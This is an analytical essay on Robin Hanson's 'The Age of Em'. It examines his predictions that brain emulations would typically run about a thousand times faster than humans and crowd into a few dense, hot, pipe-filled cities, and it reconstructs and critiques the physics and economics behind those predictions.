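# Robin Hanson's predictions in The Age of Em of fast minds and dense, hot cities

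## The book, its premise and what it predicts

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tries to work out what the world would be like if companies could make cheap software copies of human brains and put them to work. He calls such a copy an "em", short for brain emulation. The book covers nearly every side of em society, including its laws, wars, love affairs and swearing. Hanson expects the typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a human, and most ems to run on machines in a few very dense, very hot cities.

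Hanson teaches at George Mason University. He has master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. This background is relevant because his case for fast ems and hot cities draws on computer engineering and plumbing about as much as on economics.

### What an em is

An em is software that reproduces the signal processing of one particular human brain. Hanson usually compares making one to moving an old program to a new computer, as he does in his interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. A programmer could study the old program and write a new one that behaves the same, but this takes a good understanding of the original. Alternatively, the programmer could write an emulator, software that makes the new computer look like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. An em applies the emulator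 method to a brain. Its builders would need to know how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and how the cells in one person's head connect, but not how a brain produces a joke or a bad mood.

Making an em takes three technologies, which Hanson listed for the science writer John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*: cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and signal-processing models of every kind of brain cell. The computers would be highly parallel, doing many small calculations at once, as brain cells do. The scan would record each cell's location, type and connections, and the models would supply its behavior. If the resulting emulation were connected to eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, it should answer a question or do a job as the original person would. None of the three technologies was good enough when Hanson spoke to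 Horgan, but Hanson thought all of them probably would be within about a century. He expects the arrival of ems to surprise people if the cell models are the last to be ready, but not if the computers or scans are.

Horgan asked Hanson why engineers should be able to emulate brains when scientists can't explain them. Hanson answered that there are levels of explanation, and that an em needs only the lowest, an account of how each type of cell handles signals. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that cell-level signals carry everything that makes a person good at a job. If that assumption is wrong, there will be no ems, and the book's predictions about their cities won't apply.

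Hanson assumes that brains are too complicated, and too poorly understood, for anyone to redesign them. An em's owner can start it, stop it, copy it, erase it, run it faster or slower, and make a few small tweaks, but little else. The workers of the em economy therefore stay recognizably human, and what economists know about human workers still applies. Hanson also assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human abilities, so em workers are still in demand.

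An em is easy to copy onto blank hardware. The copy starts with exactly the same memories and habits as the original, and the two drift apart as their experiences differ. Changing an em's speed also depends mostly on hardware. Because a brain is so parallel, the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed. In Hanson's chapter *Scales*, this holds up to at least a million times human speed if energy and cooling are cheap enough.

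Because ems run at such different speeds, it helps to distinguish two kinds of time. Subjective time is time as the em experiences it, and objective time is time by an outside clock. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a long blog post about Hanson's book, gives the example of an em that lives through a subjective century in an objective week. A century has about 5,200 weeks, so that em runs at about 5,200 times human speed. Hanson names ems by their speeds, using the usual metric prefixes.

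| Em | Speed relative to a human | Subjective time in one objective day | Objective time for one subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli-em | one thousandth | about 86 seconds | 1,000 years |
| Human-speed em | the same | one day | one year |
| Kilo-em | 1,000 times | about 2.7 years | about 8.8 hours |
| Mega-em | 1,000,000 times | about 2,700 years | about 32 seconds |

### How Hanson builds the forecast

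Hanson starts by assuming that ems are cheap. He then takes standard results from physics, engineering, economics and other social sciences, asks what each implies for a world with cheap ems, and combines the answers into one consistent "baseline" scenario. He compares this to economic history, where historians use theory to fill the gaps between documents and artifacts. He told Fitch that he does much the same for the future, but has fewer details to work from and so must rely more on theory. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib on the day the book came out, called the result "hard social science fiction". Ordinary hard science fiction keeps to the known laws of physics, and Hanson tries to keep to those of social science as well.

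Hanson simplifies to get definite answers. He describes the em world after it has settled down and mostly leaves aside the upheaval of getting there. Where people do something today for reasons nobody fully understands, he assumes that ems will keep doing it. Most important for speeds and cities, he assumes strong competition and little regulation. On these assumptions, if ems running at a certain speed in a certain kind of city can undercut all the others, most ems will live that way, whether or not anyone would have chosen it. He accepts that strong global coordination to regulate copying could prevent this, but he thinks it would require a level of surveillance that is hard to manage.

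Hanson admits that he focuses on what is easier to analyze, like someone looking for keys under the lamppost because the light is there, and says that theorists generally do the same. He picks some values because he thinks they are the most likely, and others because they are simple and make further analysis easier, so a round figure in the book is not necessarily his best guess.

In the baseline scenario, Hanson describes what would happen if ems were the first cheap machines with human-level abilities, not whether they will be. If another kind of machine comes first, nobody builds the em cities, and the argument for them goes untested. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he says he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without assuming them.

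Dividing one figure by the other suggests that Hanson gave his assumptions about one chance in three. This estimate is rough because both figures are lower bounds and the analysis might still be somewhat useful in a world where the assumptions fail. "Usefully inform" is also a loose standard. A future with crowded em cities might well meet it even if ems ran at only fifty times human speed.

Two years later, in *Age of Em Paperback*, Hanson gave the book "at least a 5% chance" of meeting a stricter test than the one behind his 10% figure. Something like ems has to come first, and the analysis has to be "mostly right" about what happens then. He may also have become less confident. Fitch notes that the book puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. Hanson told Horgan that any scenario with at least a one percent chance of happening deserves a book of its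 own.

### The em economy in brief

Four of the book's wider predictions support its arguments about speeds and cities, and the one about wages matters most. Slate Star Codex gives the example of Google with a thousand openings for programmers. The company finds one very good, very hard-working programmer and copies her a thousand times. Every other employer can do the same, so skilled labor stops being scarce and competition drives pay down toward the cost of running an em. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Paula Klein, 2016), Hanson said wages would "barely cover the cost for an em to exist". The book predicts more precisely that once the market has ems from about 1,000 scanned humans, and about 1,000 useful tweaks to apply to them, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the rent on the hardware and its utilities. Wages are then so close to the cost of computer time, power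 and cooling that small savings on any of them can decide which ems get the work.

Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks, while today's world economy takes about fifteen years. He bases this estimate on how long today's factories take to make their own mass in products, and on the pattern of earlier jumps in growth, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. The historical pattern alone suggests a doubling time of less than a month. Even at one doubling a month, the economy would be about 4,000 times as big after a year and about 17 million times after two.

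Hanson expects the economy to double so quickly mainly because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines, so labor would no longer limit growth. Slate Star Codex partly credits the growth to the ems' fast thinking, but Hanson counts it as a myth that faster ems would add much to growth. The speed prediction could therefore be badly wrong without much effect on the growth prediction.

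Ems would spend their leisure in virtual reality, and most would also work there, in virtual offices. Low wages would be less of a hardship for them than for humans, because comfort and beautiful surroundings are cheap to simulate and no em need go hungry or fall ill. Most ems would also have no use for a body, so their location would depend on where their hardware sits and how long signals take to travel between it and other ems' hardware.

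The whole era might last only a year or two of objective time, which is one or two thousand subjective years for a kilo-em. Hanson expects some further change after that, but he does not claim to foresee what it will be.

### The speed and city predictions

The first ems would run at close to human speed. Soon afterward, according to Hanson's chapter *Variations*, most would move to a much faster common speed, which he estimates to be within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, or between 250 and 4,000 times. This range reflects uncertainty about the common speed rather than an even spread of ems across it. Later in the era, typical speeds might slowly decline as the cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

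Hanson expects working ems to run faster than milli-ems, retired ems to slow down to save money, and ems usually to run faster at leisure than at work. He also expects ems to gather at standard speeds, or speed clumps, so that they can talk to one another. Each clump would be about eight times as fast as the one below, so a clump at 1,000 times human speed would have neighbors at about 125 and 8,000. An ordinary human would be a little over three of these steps below the typical em. Faster ems would have higher status, so the clumps would also be social classes.

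Hanson's main prediction about cities is less exact. Most ems would live in a few big city-states and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. City centers would be taller than the outskirts, with denser hardware and more of the faster ems, although the very fastest would often be at the edges. Cooling pipes would take up about half of a city's volume. They might bring in ice slurry and carry out water close to boiling, in which case the hardware would be about that hot too. Hanson is less committed to the size of the cities than to some other parts of his scenario, and he considers variations with smaller ones.

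### From a 1994 paper to the 2018 edition

The idea is much older than the book. Hanson told the podcast Future Thinkers, in *FTP030*, that he wrote his first paper on the subject over the Christmas vacation of his first year as a doctoral student, in 1993, and published it the next year in "an obscure journal". The paper was *If Uploads Come First*; "upload" is the older word for an em. In it he argued that computers might well match the human brain's power long before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence, so copying a brain would be the shortcut. He then mostly put the subject aside for twenty years.

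Hanson first announced the book for March 2016, but Oxford University Press published the hardback on 1 June of that year. A revised paperback followed on 5 June 2018, with 18% more text and 42% more citations. Hanson counts five new sections in it, "Anthropomorphize", "Motivation", "Slavery", "Foom" and "After Ems". None of these is about speeds or cities, and Hanson mentioned no change to his estimates for either when he announced the new edition. His estimates that ems typically run a thousand times faster than humans, that speed clumps differ by a factor of eight, and that cooling pipes take up half of a city's volume all date from 2016, and there is no sign that he has revised them.

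## Why most ems would run about a thousand times faster than people

Hanson treats speed as something employers buy by paying for more hardware, so the typical em's speed depends on what extra speed costs and what it is worth. Cost does little to narrow the range of plausible speeds. His estimate of a thousand times human speed depends much more on how far apart ems can be and still talk comfortably, and on how quickly their jobs change.

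### What speed costs

In a computer running a slow em, each processor can simulate many brain cells in turn. To run the same em twice as fast, the owner installs twice as many processors and assigns half as many cells to each, which costs about twice as much. Eventually this stops working, because a single cell's calculations take some minimum time however many processors there are. Hanson uses the term "top cheap speed" for the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed.

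In *Scales*, Hanson estimates how fast an em could run in two ways. The first compares reaction times. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest known circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, so about 13 billion switching cycles fit into one neuron's reaction time. If a program needs 10,000 cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, the em can run about 1.3 million times as fast as a human. The second compares signal speeds. Nerve fibers carry signals at 0.5 to 120 meters per second, and circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, which is roughly one million to 300 million times as fast. Both methods give at least a million times human speed. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a Singularity Summit talk, Hanson (2012) suggested that cost might stay roughly proportional to speed up to ten million times human speed.

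Hanson assumes the figure of 10,000 cycles, and his only support for it is that quite complex parallel programs can run in that many. The fastest known circuits may also be too expensive or too hot for everyday use. But a kilo-em needs only a thousandth of the top cheap speed, which leaves a lot of room for error. An ordinary processor running at four billion cycles per second completes 80 million cycles in 20 milliseconds, so at 10,000 cycles per firing, an em on such chips could still run 8,000 times as fast as a human. If each firing took 100,000 cycles on the same chips, the limit would be 800 times human speed, and the typical em might have to be slower than Hanson expects.

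Traffic between processors is a harder problem. Brain cells have a great many connections, and if every processor needed data from the whole brain at every step, adding processors would soon stop helping. But signals in real brains travel slowly through the space between cells, so a designer could cut the simulated brain into small cubes, each of which exchanges signals only with its neighbors. Smaller cubes have more surface for their volume, though. If the number of cubes rises in proportion to speed, the traffic each processor handles grows as the cube root of the speedup, or tenfold for a kilo-em. Cost would then stay close to proportional to speed only if traffic were a small part of the total cost at human speed.

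At the slow end, the limit is memory. An em needs somewhere to store its mind however slowly it runs, so its running cost is roughly

cost = a × speed + m

where a is the price of computing per unit of speed and m is the price of memory. The two parts are equal when speed is m/a, which is the base speed. Far above it, halving an em's speed halves the bill. At the base speed it saves only a quarter, and below that even less.

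Katja Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reported Hanson's estimates of this speed, which he based on figures for the brain's memory and computing collected by her group, AI Impacts. The estimates span eight orders of magnitude, from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁶ of human speed, with a middle value of 10⁻¹⁰. An em that had run at the middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. The estimates also assume that the prices of computing and memory will keep falling at similar rates. In the book's chapter summaries, Hanson says more cautiously that cost is probably proportional to speed down to at least a millionth of human speed.

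For working ems, this uncertainty hardly matters. Dividing the cost by the speed gives the price of a subjective hour, a + m/speed. At human speed, memory adds one part in ten billion to that price on the middle estimate, and one part in a million on the highest. An employer who needs a thousand hours of programming can therefore run either a thousand human-speed ems or one kilo-em for an hour, and pay almost the same. Across at least a trillionfold range, from a millionth of human speed to a million times it, no speed is much cheaper to run than any other per subjective hour.

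### How far apart ems can talk

Two ems can meet in virtual reality without moving their hardware, as long as neither notices the signal delay. Humans react in about a tenth of a second at best. A kilo-em reacts in a tenth of a millisecond, and in that time light travels only 30 kilometers. A signal has to go out and the response has to come back, so the greatest comfortable distance is

distance = (speed of light × human reaction time) / (2 × speedup)

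The formula gives 15,000 kilometers at human speed, enough for a meeting across most of the Earth, and 15 kilometers for a kilo-em, which matches the book. In the talk, Hanson moved up in steps of sixteen, and the formula also matches his rounded distances. The table applies it to his first three steps and to a kilo-em. The heights are based on a person 1.7 meters tall, and the careers last a subjective century.

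| Speed relative to a human | Comfortable talking distance | Height of a matching body | Objective length of the career | Doublings of the economy in that career, at one a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | about 940 km | 11 cm | 6.25 years | 75 |
| 256 times | about 60 km | 7 mm | 4.7 months | 4.7 |
| 1,000 times | 15 km | 1.7 mm | 37 days | 1.2 |
| 4,100 times | about 4 km | 0.4 mm | 9 days | 0.3 |

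Faster ems would have smaller bodies because short limbs swing faster than long ones. Human reaction times suit human arms and legs, so an em that thinks sixteen times as fast would find a full-sized body sluggish. A body one sixteenth as tall would feel about right. Hanson guessed in the talk that only about 20% of ems would do physical work and need a body.

The distances are upper limits. Light travels about a third slower in glass fiber than in empty space, which cuts the kilo-em's 15 kilometers to about 10, and any delay in the network's switches would cut it further.

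### What employers would pay for

Some jobs determine how fast an em needs to think. An em steering a supertanker can think slowly because the ship responds slowly, while an em controlling a small, quick machine needs to think fast. Ems who spend their days talking to humans would run near human speed.

Competition pushes other ems to go faster. During a software project that takes five years at human speed, the em economy would double sixty times, at one doubling a month, and customers might want something else by the end. A kilo-em could do the same work in under two days. Hanson expects two groups racing to finish the same program to both run as fast as possible, making the race expensive and very short. Bargaining has a similar effect, because the faster side has more time to think between offers.

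Much of the gain from winning a race or a bargain comes at someone else's expense. That may be part of why Hanson lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures of the em world. Ems might run faster than is best for them as a group.

Hanson also thinks speed would be very useful for coordination. In the talk he described a firm of 341 people in which every four workers share a boss, and every four bosses share another boss. It has 256 workers, 64 line bosses and 21 managers above them. He would replace the 21 managers with a single em running 21 times as fast. The computing costs the same, but this em doesn't need to meet with twenty colleagues, because it already knows everything they would have told each other. When it meets with the line bosses, they speed up during the meeting.

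One very fast programmer could likewise write all of a large program whose parts have to fit together. But someone who does many jobs is usually worse at each of them and loses time switching. An em's mind also grows inflexible with experience, which limits its useful career to perhaps a few subjective centuries. It can spend them on many related tasks over a short objective time, or on a few tasks over a long one. Hanson expects managers and programmers to take on many related tasks and run fast.

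Ems would run even faster during leisure than at work. An em that works at human speed could rest at about 720 times that speed, taking a full subjective day off and returning to its desk two minutes later.

### Where the figure of a thousand comes from

Two statements in Hanson's chapter summaries concern ems slower than kilo-ems, which run a thousand times faster than people. These slower ems can interact fully across a city without moving their brains, which is a reason not to run much faster than a kilo-em. They also "suffer jobs changing before careers end", which is a reason not to run much slower. The following calculation reconstructs how these limits could produce his estimate.

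Hanson expects ems typically to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy, so that their skills stay useful. Training is expensive, and he expects most ems to be at a subjective age of 50 or more, where productivity peaks. But an experienced em is only worth copying if the job it learned still exists. If an em with thirty years of experience ran at ten times human speed, it would have started learning its job three objective years ago. An economy that doubles every month would have doubled 36 times since then, making the em's experience close to useless. Fitting a century-long career into a one-month doubling takes 1,200 times human speed. A fifty-year career would need only 600 times, and a century in a two-week doubling would need about 2,600.

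The size of the city sets the upper limit on speed. In a city 15 kilometers across, ems can talk comfortably from one side to the other at up to 1,000 times human speed. Doubling the width halves the limit, so the range in *Variations*, 250 to 4,000 times human speed, corresponds to cities from 60 down to about 4 kilometers across.

The lower limit on an em's speed can exceed the upper one. The lower limit depends on the growth rate of the economy and the length of a career, and the upper limit depends on the speed of light and the size of a city. In a city 100 kilometers across, with the economy doubling every month, an em could not both keep its job for a century and talk to everyone in town, because the first would require running at least 1,200 times human speed and the second no more than 150 times.

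The lower limit is also fairly flexible. At today's doubling time of fifteen years, a forty-year human career spans nearly three doublings, and people manage by retraining. In an economy that doubles monthly, an em would experience change at today's pace if it ran at 180 times human speed, a bit below Hanson's range. If the economy took a year to double, a century-long career would fit into one doubling at 100 times human speed. Reviewers dispute the monthly doubling, and the speed estimate depends on it. Speeds in the hundreds or low thousands look reasonable if Hanson is right about growth, but if growth is slower, this argument gives ems much less reason to run so fast.

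### Why not run everyone at top speed?

Online critics of Hanson's scenario pointed out that proportional cost seems to favor speeds above a thousand times human speed, since an hour of thought costs the same at any speed up to a million times human speed and being faster is so often an advantage. One critic returned to the example of the firm with 341 employees. Instead of 256 workers and 64 line bosses at human speed, it could have sixteen workers, four line bosses and one chief, all running at sixteen times human speed. These 21 ems would do about the same work for about the same money and be much easier to manage.

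The critic also said that the slower firm wastes memory, because it must store sixteen times as many minds. On Hanson's figures for the base speed, this waste is trivial unless a running em needs a far more expensive kind of memory than a stored one. The rest of the objection is right about the example, at least where the workers are interchangeable. A firm translating a book into 256 languages may still need 256 minds. But Hanson already expects the typical em to be far faster than a human, so the objection undermines his estimate only if the same reasoning still holds from a thousand up to a million times human speed.

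Hanson answered that fast ems have to sit close together to talk, which means paying for expensive land near the center of the city. The critic replied that even on cheap land a fast em would have millions of others within reach, and could slow down for the occasional distant conversation. Hanson responded that a task usually requires talking to particular people, and that most tasks have a time when they need to be done, so there is little reward for finishing much sooner.

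An em that doubles its speed uses twice as much hardware and can talk only half as far, which covers a quarter of the area. If the city's hardware is spread evenly over its area, the em can therefore reach only an eighth as many others of its own speed. Going from a kilo-em to a mega-em cuts the number by a factor of a billion. If a kilo-em could reach a trillion others, roughly the size of group that Hanson expects in the em era, a mega-em could reach about a thousand, enough for a firm but not for a city. All of them would be within 15 meters, and the number would be lower if the hardware were stacked higher than that.

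Hanson explains well why most ems would not run at a million times human speed, but his explanation is weaker for 8,000 times. On the same assumptions, an em at that speed could still reach about two billion others, and it isn't obvious what it would be missing. His argument for a speed nearer a thousand depends on large gains from being in touch with an entire city, which are also the basis of his case for big cities.

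A different objection is that the distance formula is about comfortable conversation, and ems can do a lot of useful work without talking live. People today send a text and do something else until the answer arrives. A kilo-em writing to the far side of the Earth would wait a little over two subjective minutes for a signal to make the round trip. Even a mega-em would wait only 100 subjective seconds for a signal to cross a 15-kilometer city and return.

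This weakens the case more than the argument about cost does, because it reduces the upper limit on speed to an inconvenience, and one that matters more in some jobs than in others. Managing and negotiating involve a lot of quick back-and-forth, and people still hold meetings after decades of email. A programmer working alone could ignore the limit almost completely. Hanson seems to allow for this, since he says that very fast individuals or small teams might spend their subjective lifetimes building a single piece of software. The 15 kilometers give managers a good reason to stay near one another, but they don't give us much reason to think that nobody would run much faster than a kilo-em.

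### Speed clumps and speed classes

Messages work less well between ems of different speeds, because the faster em spends most of the wait on the slower one's thinking. If a slower em takes one minute of its own time to answer a question, an em eight times as fast waits eight minutes for the answer. An em 64 times as fast waits about an hour, and one 512 times as fast waits eight and a half hours. The slower em can speed up for an important conversation. A short burst might be cheap if its hardware can absorb the extra heat, but a longer one means transferring the mind to a faster machine, which could be expensive.

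Running at a common speed avoids all this, and once many ems have settled on one, it becomes more attractive to everybody else. Larger steps between the resulting clumps give each clump more ems to talk to, but leave more jobs at a speed that doesn't quite suit them. With the book's ratio of about eight, no job has to run more than 2.8 times faster or slower than its ideal speed. With the talk's ratio of sixteen, the worst mismatch is fourfold. Either seems tolerable, and the reasoning doesn't favor one over the other, so the prediction that ems would form clumps is much safer than the prediction of eightfold spacing.

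The clumps would become social classes because many marks of status go with speed. Hanson expects faster ems to be the bosses, host the meetings, win the arguments and hear the news first. Slow ems would remind others of humans and retirees, who could not compete for jobs, and would also seem closer to death. If the em era lasted two objective years, an em running at a millionth of human speed would experience about one minute of it.

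Hanson also says that faster ems would be richer. When wages barely cover running costs, however, a mega-em earns about a thousand times as much per objective hour as a kilo-em but also spends about a thousand times as much on hardware, so it has no more left over for each hour it experiences. It does control far more expensive equipment, and a single fast boss could own a large share of a firm. The argument for classes is most convincing at the top, where speed comes with power, and less so between ordinary workers in neighboring clumps.

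Speed would also be a poor way to show off, since anyone with a little money can buy some for an afternoon. Hanson expects ems to impress each other more with clever talk than with fast talk. Status might depend on the usual speed of an em's clan, meaning all the copies of the same original human, so a worker who speeds up to meet the boss would still have a worker's status.

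## Why ems would crowd into a few dense, hot cities

Hanson's case for a typical speed near a thousand times human speed depends on ems gaining a lot from being in touch with a whole city. He estimates that gain from human cities, where people and firms produce more when many others are nearby. Economists call this extra output agglomeration gains. Hanson argues that ems could enjoy these gains without most of the problems that limit human cities, and that good plumbing could cool even an enormous city full of computers.

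### What a bigger city is worth

In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), Hanson compares human cities with others half their size. Per person, the larger cities produce about 10% more output and 21% more patents, with 11% less road and 9% less electrical cable. They also have 12% more crime, 17% more AIDS cases and 34% higher costs from traffic congestion.

Most other estimates of the gain in output are close to his. *Cities Sell Knowledge AI Sells It* gives a typical gain of 5–10% in measures such as wages for each doubling of population. The physicist Bettencourt, in *The Origins of Scaling in Cities*, found that the output of American metropolitan areas rose with population to the power of 1.126, or 9% more per person for each doubling. Scientific American's *Bigger Cities Do More with Less* puts the gain in wages and patents at around 15%.

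These gains compound with each doubling of population. Going from a city of ten million to one of a trillion takes almost 17 doublings, and at 10% each, output per person would rise nearly fivefold. Nobody has data on cities close to that size, and Bettencourt's explanation of the gains is a reason to expect less. In his theory, which he discussed again in Mindscape's *Luis Bettencourt on the Universal Properties of Self-Organizing Cities* (2026), bigger cities produce more because their residents interact more, with interactions per person rising as the sixth root of population. An em in the city of a trillion would need almost seven times as many interactions as someone in the city of ten million. Running faster wouldn't give the em more time for them, because a subjective day has 24 hours at any speed.

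Big cities may also matter less to a whole economy than people tend to think. In *Are Big Cities Important for Economic Growth?*, Turner and Weil (2025) estimated that if no American city had grown past one million people since 1900, national output in 2010 would have been only 8% lower, even counting the lost inventions.

Even a small advantage is enough for Hanson's argument, though. Em wages are close to running costs, so an employer who gets 10% more work from the same hardware can undercut everyone else. By his figure, a trillion ems in one city would each produce 37% more than if they were split among ten cities. The relationship between output and population in Turner and Weil's data for 2010 gives about 20%, which would still be a large advantage in such a competitive market.

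### Why human cities stop growing

Farmers mostly lived in the smallest settlements, with only about 75% as many people in towns of any given size as in towns half as large. In rich countries today, people are spread about evenly over all sizes, from towns of a few thousand up to the largest city. Hanson attributes the change to greater gains from specialization and innovation, and to lower costs of crime, disease and transport. He expects ems to shift further toward large cities, because good computer security can protect them from theft, assault and infection.

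Travel is the biggest remaining burden. In *City Travel Scaling*, Hanson quotes an example from the physicist Geoffrey West, in which 1,600 people visit a part of Boston once a month from four kilometers away, but only 400 do so from eight kilometers away. Two ems who meet in virtual reality don't travel. It hardly matters where in the city their hardware is, as long as they are within comfortable talking distance, which is 15 kilometers for a kilo-em.

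Hanson thinks this could cause a shift from an even spread of city sizes to a few huge cities, or even one. In that case, nations and cities would merge. In Turner and Weil's model, all production would end up in the most productive city if workers and capital could move freely and there were no congestion. In reality, production stays spread across cities because crowding gets expensive.

Ems would still have some congestion, because their networks would have to carry all those meetings. In *Variations*, Hanson expects communication to become more expensive relative to computing over the em era. This would lengthen delays and bring ems who meet closer together.

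His figure of a trillion ems per community comes partly from a historical pattern. In *A City Is A Village Of Villages*, he notes that a typical forager band had about thirty people, a farming village about a thousand and a modern city about a million. Each number is roughly the square of the one before, so the next would be a trillion, with a range from ten billion to a hundred trillion. Three data points are weak evidence, and Hanson says the pattern can't continue for another era after that. In the book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, he expects many billions of ems and "perhaps trillions", so a community of a trillion might include most of them.

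### Getting the heat out

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. If a city doubles in width, depth and height, it has eight times as much hardware to cool but only four times as much surface through which to bring in coolant. Hanson discusses this problem in his blog post *A Future Of Pipes*. One reader pointed out that it arises only if cities get taller as they get wider, because a city that only spreads outward gains surface as fast as volume. Hanson expects em cities to grow upward as well as outward.

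Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, relies on fractal cooling pipes, which branch again and again to carry cool fluid to near every point in the city and hot fluid back out. Imagine that the smallest pipes each serve a block of one cubic meter, the next size up serves two blocks, the next serves four, and so on. In the designs he has in mind, each size of pipe takes up about the same fraction of the city, so

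pipe share = f × log₂(city volume / block volume)

where f is the fraction for one size of pipe. A city twice as large needs just one more size. The drop in pressure along the pipes also grows only as the logarithm of the city's volume. Agglomeration gains grow as a power of city size, and a power eventually outgrows any logarithm, so Hanson concludes that larger cities can easily pay for their extra cooling.

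Critics correctly replied that a share that keeps growing must eventually reach 100%, but a city would have to be enormous to reach that limit. For example, using figures that are not Hanson's, a city 15 kilometers square and one kilometer tall with pipes filling half of it needs about 38 sizes of pipe, each taking up 1.3% of the volume. The pipes would fill the whole city after another 38 doublings, when it would be almost fifty times as large as the Earth. Hanson answered that engineers can change the pressure instead of adding pipes, so the cost can keep growing logarithmically indefinitely.

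Animals are a less reassuring precedent because their energy use rises only as the three-quarters power of their mass. An animal sixteen times as heavy uses about eight times as much energy. West attributes this to the limits of the body's piping. Hanson doubts this explanation, and says that if it is right, evolution never produced the better designs that engineers now know.

### Why the city would be hot

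The heat that water carries away each second is its flow rate multiplied by its heat capacity and its rise in temperature. As another illustration, not Hanson's, suppose a district produces a gigawatt of heat, as much as a large power station's electrical output. If the water warms by 100°C on its way through, the district needs about 2,400 kilograms of it per second. A rise of only 10°C would require 24,000 kilograms per second, and pipes with about ten times the cross-section to carry it at the same speed.

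Space is expensive in a dense city, so cooling water should come in as cold as possible and leave as hot as possible. Hanson suggests that pipes might bring in a slurry of ice and water and take out water close to boiling. Melting ice absorbs extra heat, so a slurry that is half ice would cut the flow needed to remove a gigawatt of heat to about 1,700 kilograms per second. But water can leave at nearly 100°C only if the last hardware it passes is at least that hot, which means that much of the city would be that hot too.

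Boiling the water would remove even more heat per kilogram, but steam at ordinary pressure takes up more than a thousand times as much space as water. Boiling also complicates the equipment because operators have to capture the vapor and turn it back into liquid, as MIT's *Startup's nuclear-inspired cooling system could make data centers more sustainable* explains.

Manufacturers already rate some military chips for use at up to 125°C, so near-boiling hardware is possible, though chips generally work better when cooler. The minimum energy to erase a bit also rises with absolute temperature, and is about 27% higher at 100°C than at 20°C. Running a city hot, as Hanson predicts, would lose some efficiency but allow much smaller pipes.

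Data center operators have already moved some way toward the liquid cooling Hanson describes. *The Cooling Supplement*, a trade publication, says AI has brought in "the liquid cooling era", although companies could buy water-cooled computers as early as 1964. Bruno Michel of IBM told Scientific American that cooling an advanced supercomputer would take a few cubic kilometers of air per day. Running a whole city of computers near the boiling point of water would be a much bigger step.

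### Half for hardware, half for energy and cooling

Ordinary computers erase information all the time, and physics sets a minimum energy cost for doing so. In 2013 Hanson expected chips to reach that minimum around 2035. Further savings would then require reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and uses less energy per operation the more slowly it runs. The drawback is that slower operations tie up the hardware for longer. If an operation takes time t, then

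cost per operation = p·t + k/t

where p is the rent on the hardware per unit of time and k reflects the price of energy and cooling. The slope of this cost is p − k/t², which is zero when t = √(k/p). At that point both terms equal √(pk), so the cheapest plan spends as much on hardware as on energy and cooling. Running twice as fast would halve the rent but double the energy bill, raising the total by 25%. Running half as fast would cost the same 25% extra. The ems themselves needn't slow down, because their owners can spread each mind over more hardware.

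Hanson infers half the volume from half the cost by arguing that the main expense of cooling is the pipes and the space they occupy. This step is much weaker than the algebra. Part of the energy and cooling budget pays for generating power, and advanced hardware may cost far more per cubic meter than pipes. If hardware cost ten times as much, and the whole energy and cooling half of the budget went on pipes, they would fill about 90% of the city. Hanson has good reason to expect pipes to take up a lot of space, but "half" is only a rough guess.

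Reversible computing is also still immature. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that it might soon power AI after decades of research, but described the energy savings as theoretical. If ems had to run on ordinary chips, slowing down wouldn't save energy in the same way, and there would be no reason to expect an equal split.

The biggest cities would badly need these savings. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so an equally efficient kilo-em would use 20 kilowatts. A trillion of them would use about a thousand times as much energy as humanity does now, and cooling them would take more than 200 times the flow of the Amazon, even if the water warmed by 100°C. Hanson expects reversible ems to use much less energy than brains running at the same speed, but even with a thousandfold saving, the city would need nearly a quarter of the Amazon's flow. He says cooling doesn't seem to limit city size where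 there are "big reservoirs of cool fluids", but that is a very demanding condition for a city of a trillion kilo-ems.

### How the city would be laid out

High rents would push buildings in the city center higher and deeper, as they do in human cities. *Infrastructure*, the book's chapter on the physical city, predicts denser computers in the center, even if they cost more per operation, and lighter ones on the upper floors to reduce the load on the structure. Builders would put up modular buildings quickly and join them into a lattice to resist the wind. These buildings wouldn't last as long as ours or withstand earthquakes as well. Auctions in which firms bid for packages of space and utilities could replace much zoning.

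Hanson expects the faster ems to live mostly in the center, which the distance limit may explain. In a round city 30 kilometers across, a kilo-em in the middle can talk comfortably with everyone, while one at the edge can reach only 39% of the area. An em half as fast can reach everyone from anywhere, so it has less reason to pay for a central address. But the very fastest ems would often live at the edge. A mega-em can talk comfortably only within 15 meters, so it gains little from a central location and can rent somewhere cheaper. Because ems gather at a few standard speeds, the city might separate into districts by speed.

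Goods would seem to move very slowly to ems. A truck traveling 15 kilometers at 60 kilometers per hour takes fifteen minutes, which a kilo-em would experience as about ten days. Factories would therefore make as much as possible close to where ems need it.

Em cities would have little room for humans. Ems might cover large parts of a city, or even all of it, to keep out dust and moisture, and the heat, pressure and chemicals inside could be deadly to humans. Most humans would live far away, supported by income from their investments.

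### Growing cities and slower ems

As an em city grows, signals take longer to cross it, which eventually hinders its fastest residents. Hanson therefore expects typical em speeds to decline slowly.

The speed at which ems can talk comfortably across a city might fall fairly quickly by human standards. Suppose the economy doubles every month and a city's volume grows with it, evenly in all directions. The city's width then doubles every three months, which halves that speed. After a year, a limit that started at 1,000 times human speed would be about 60. A kilo-em would experience the first three months as 250 years, so the change might well feel gradual to that em. But ems would find it steadily harder to talk across the whole city while running fast enough to keep their skills useful.

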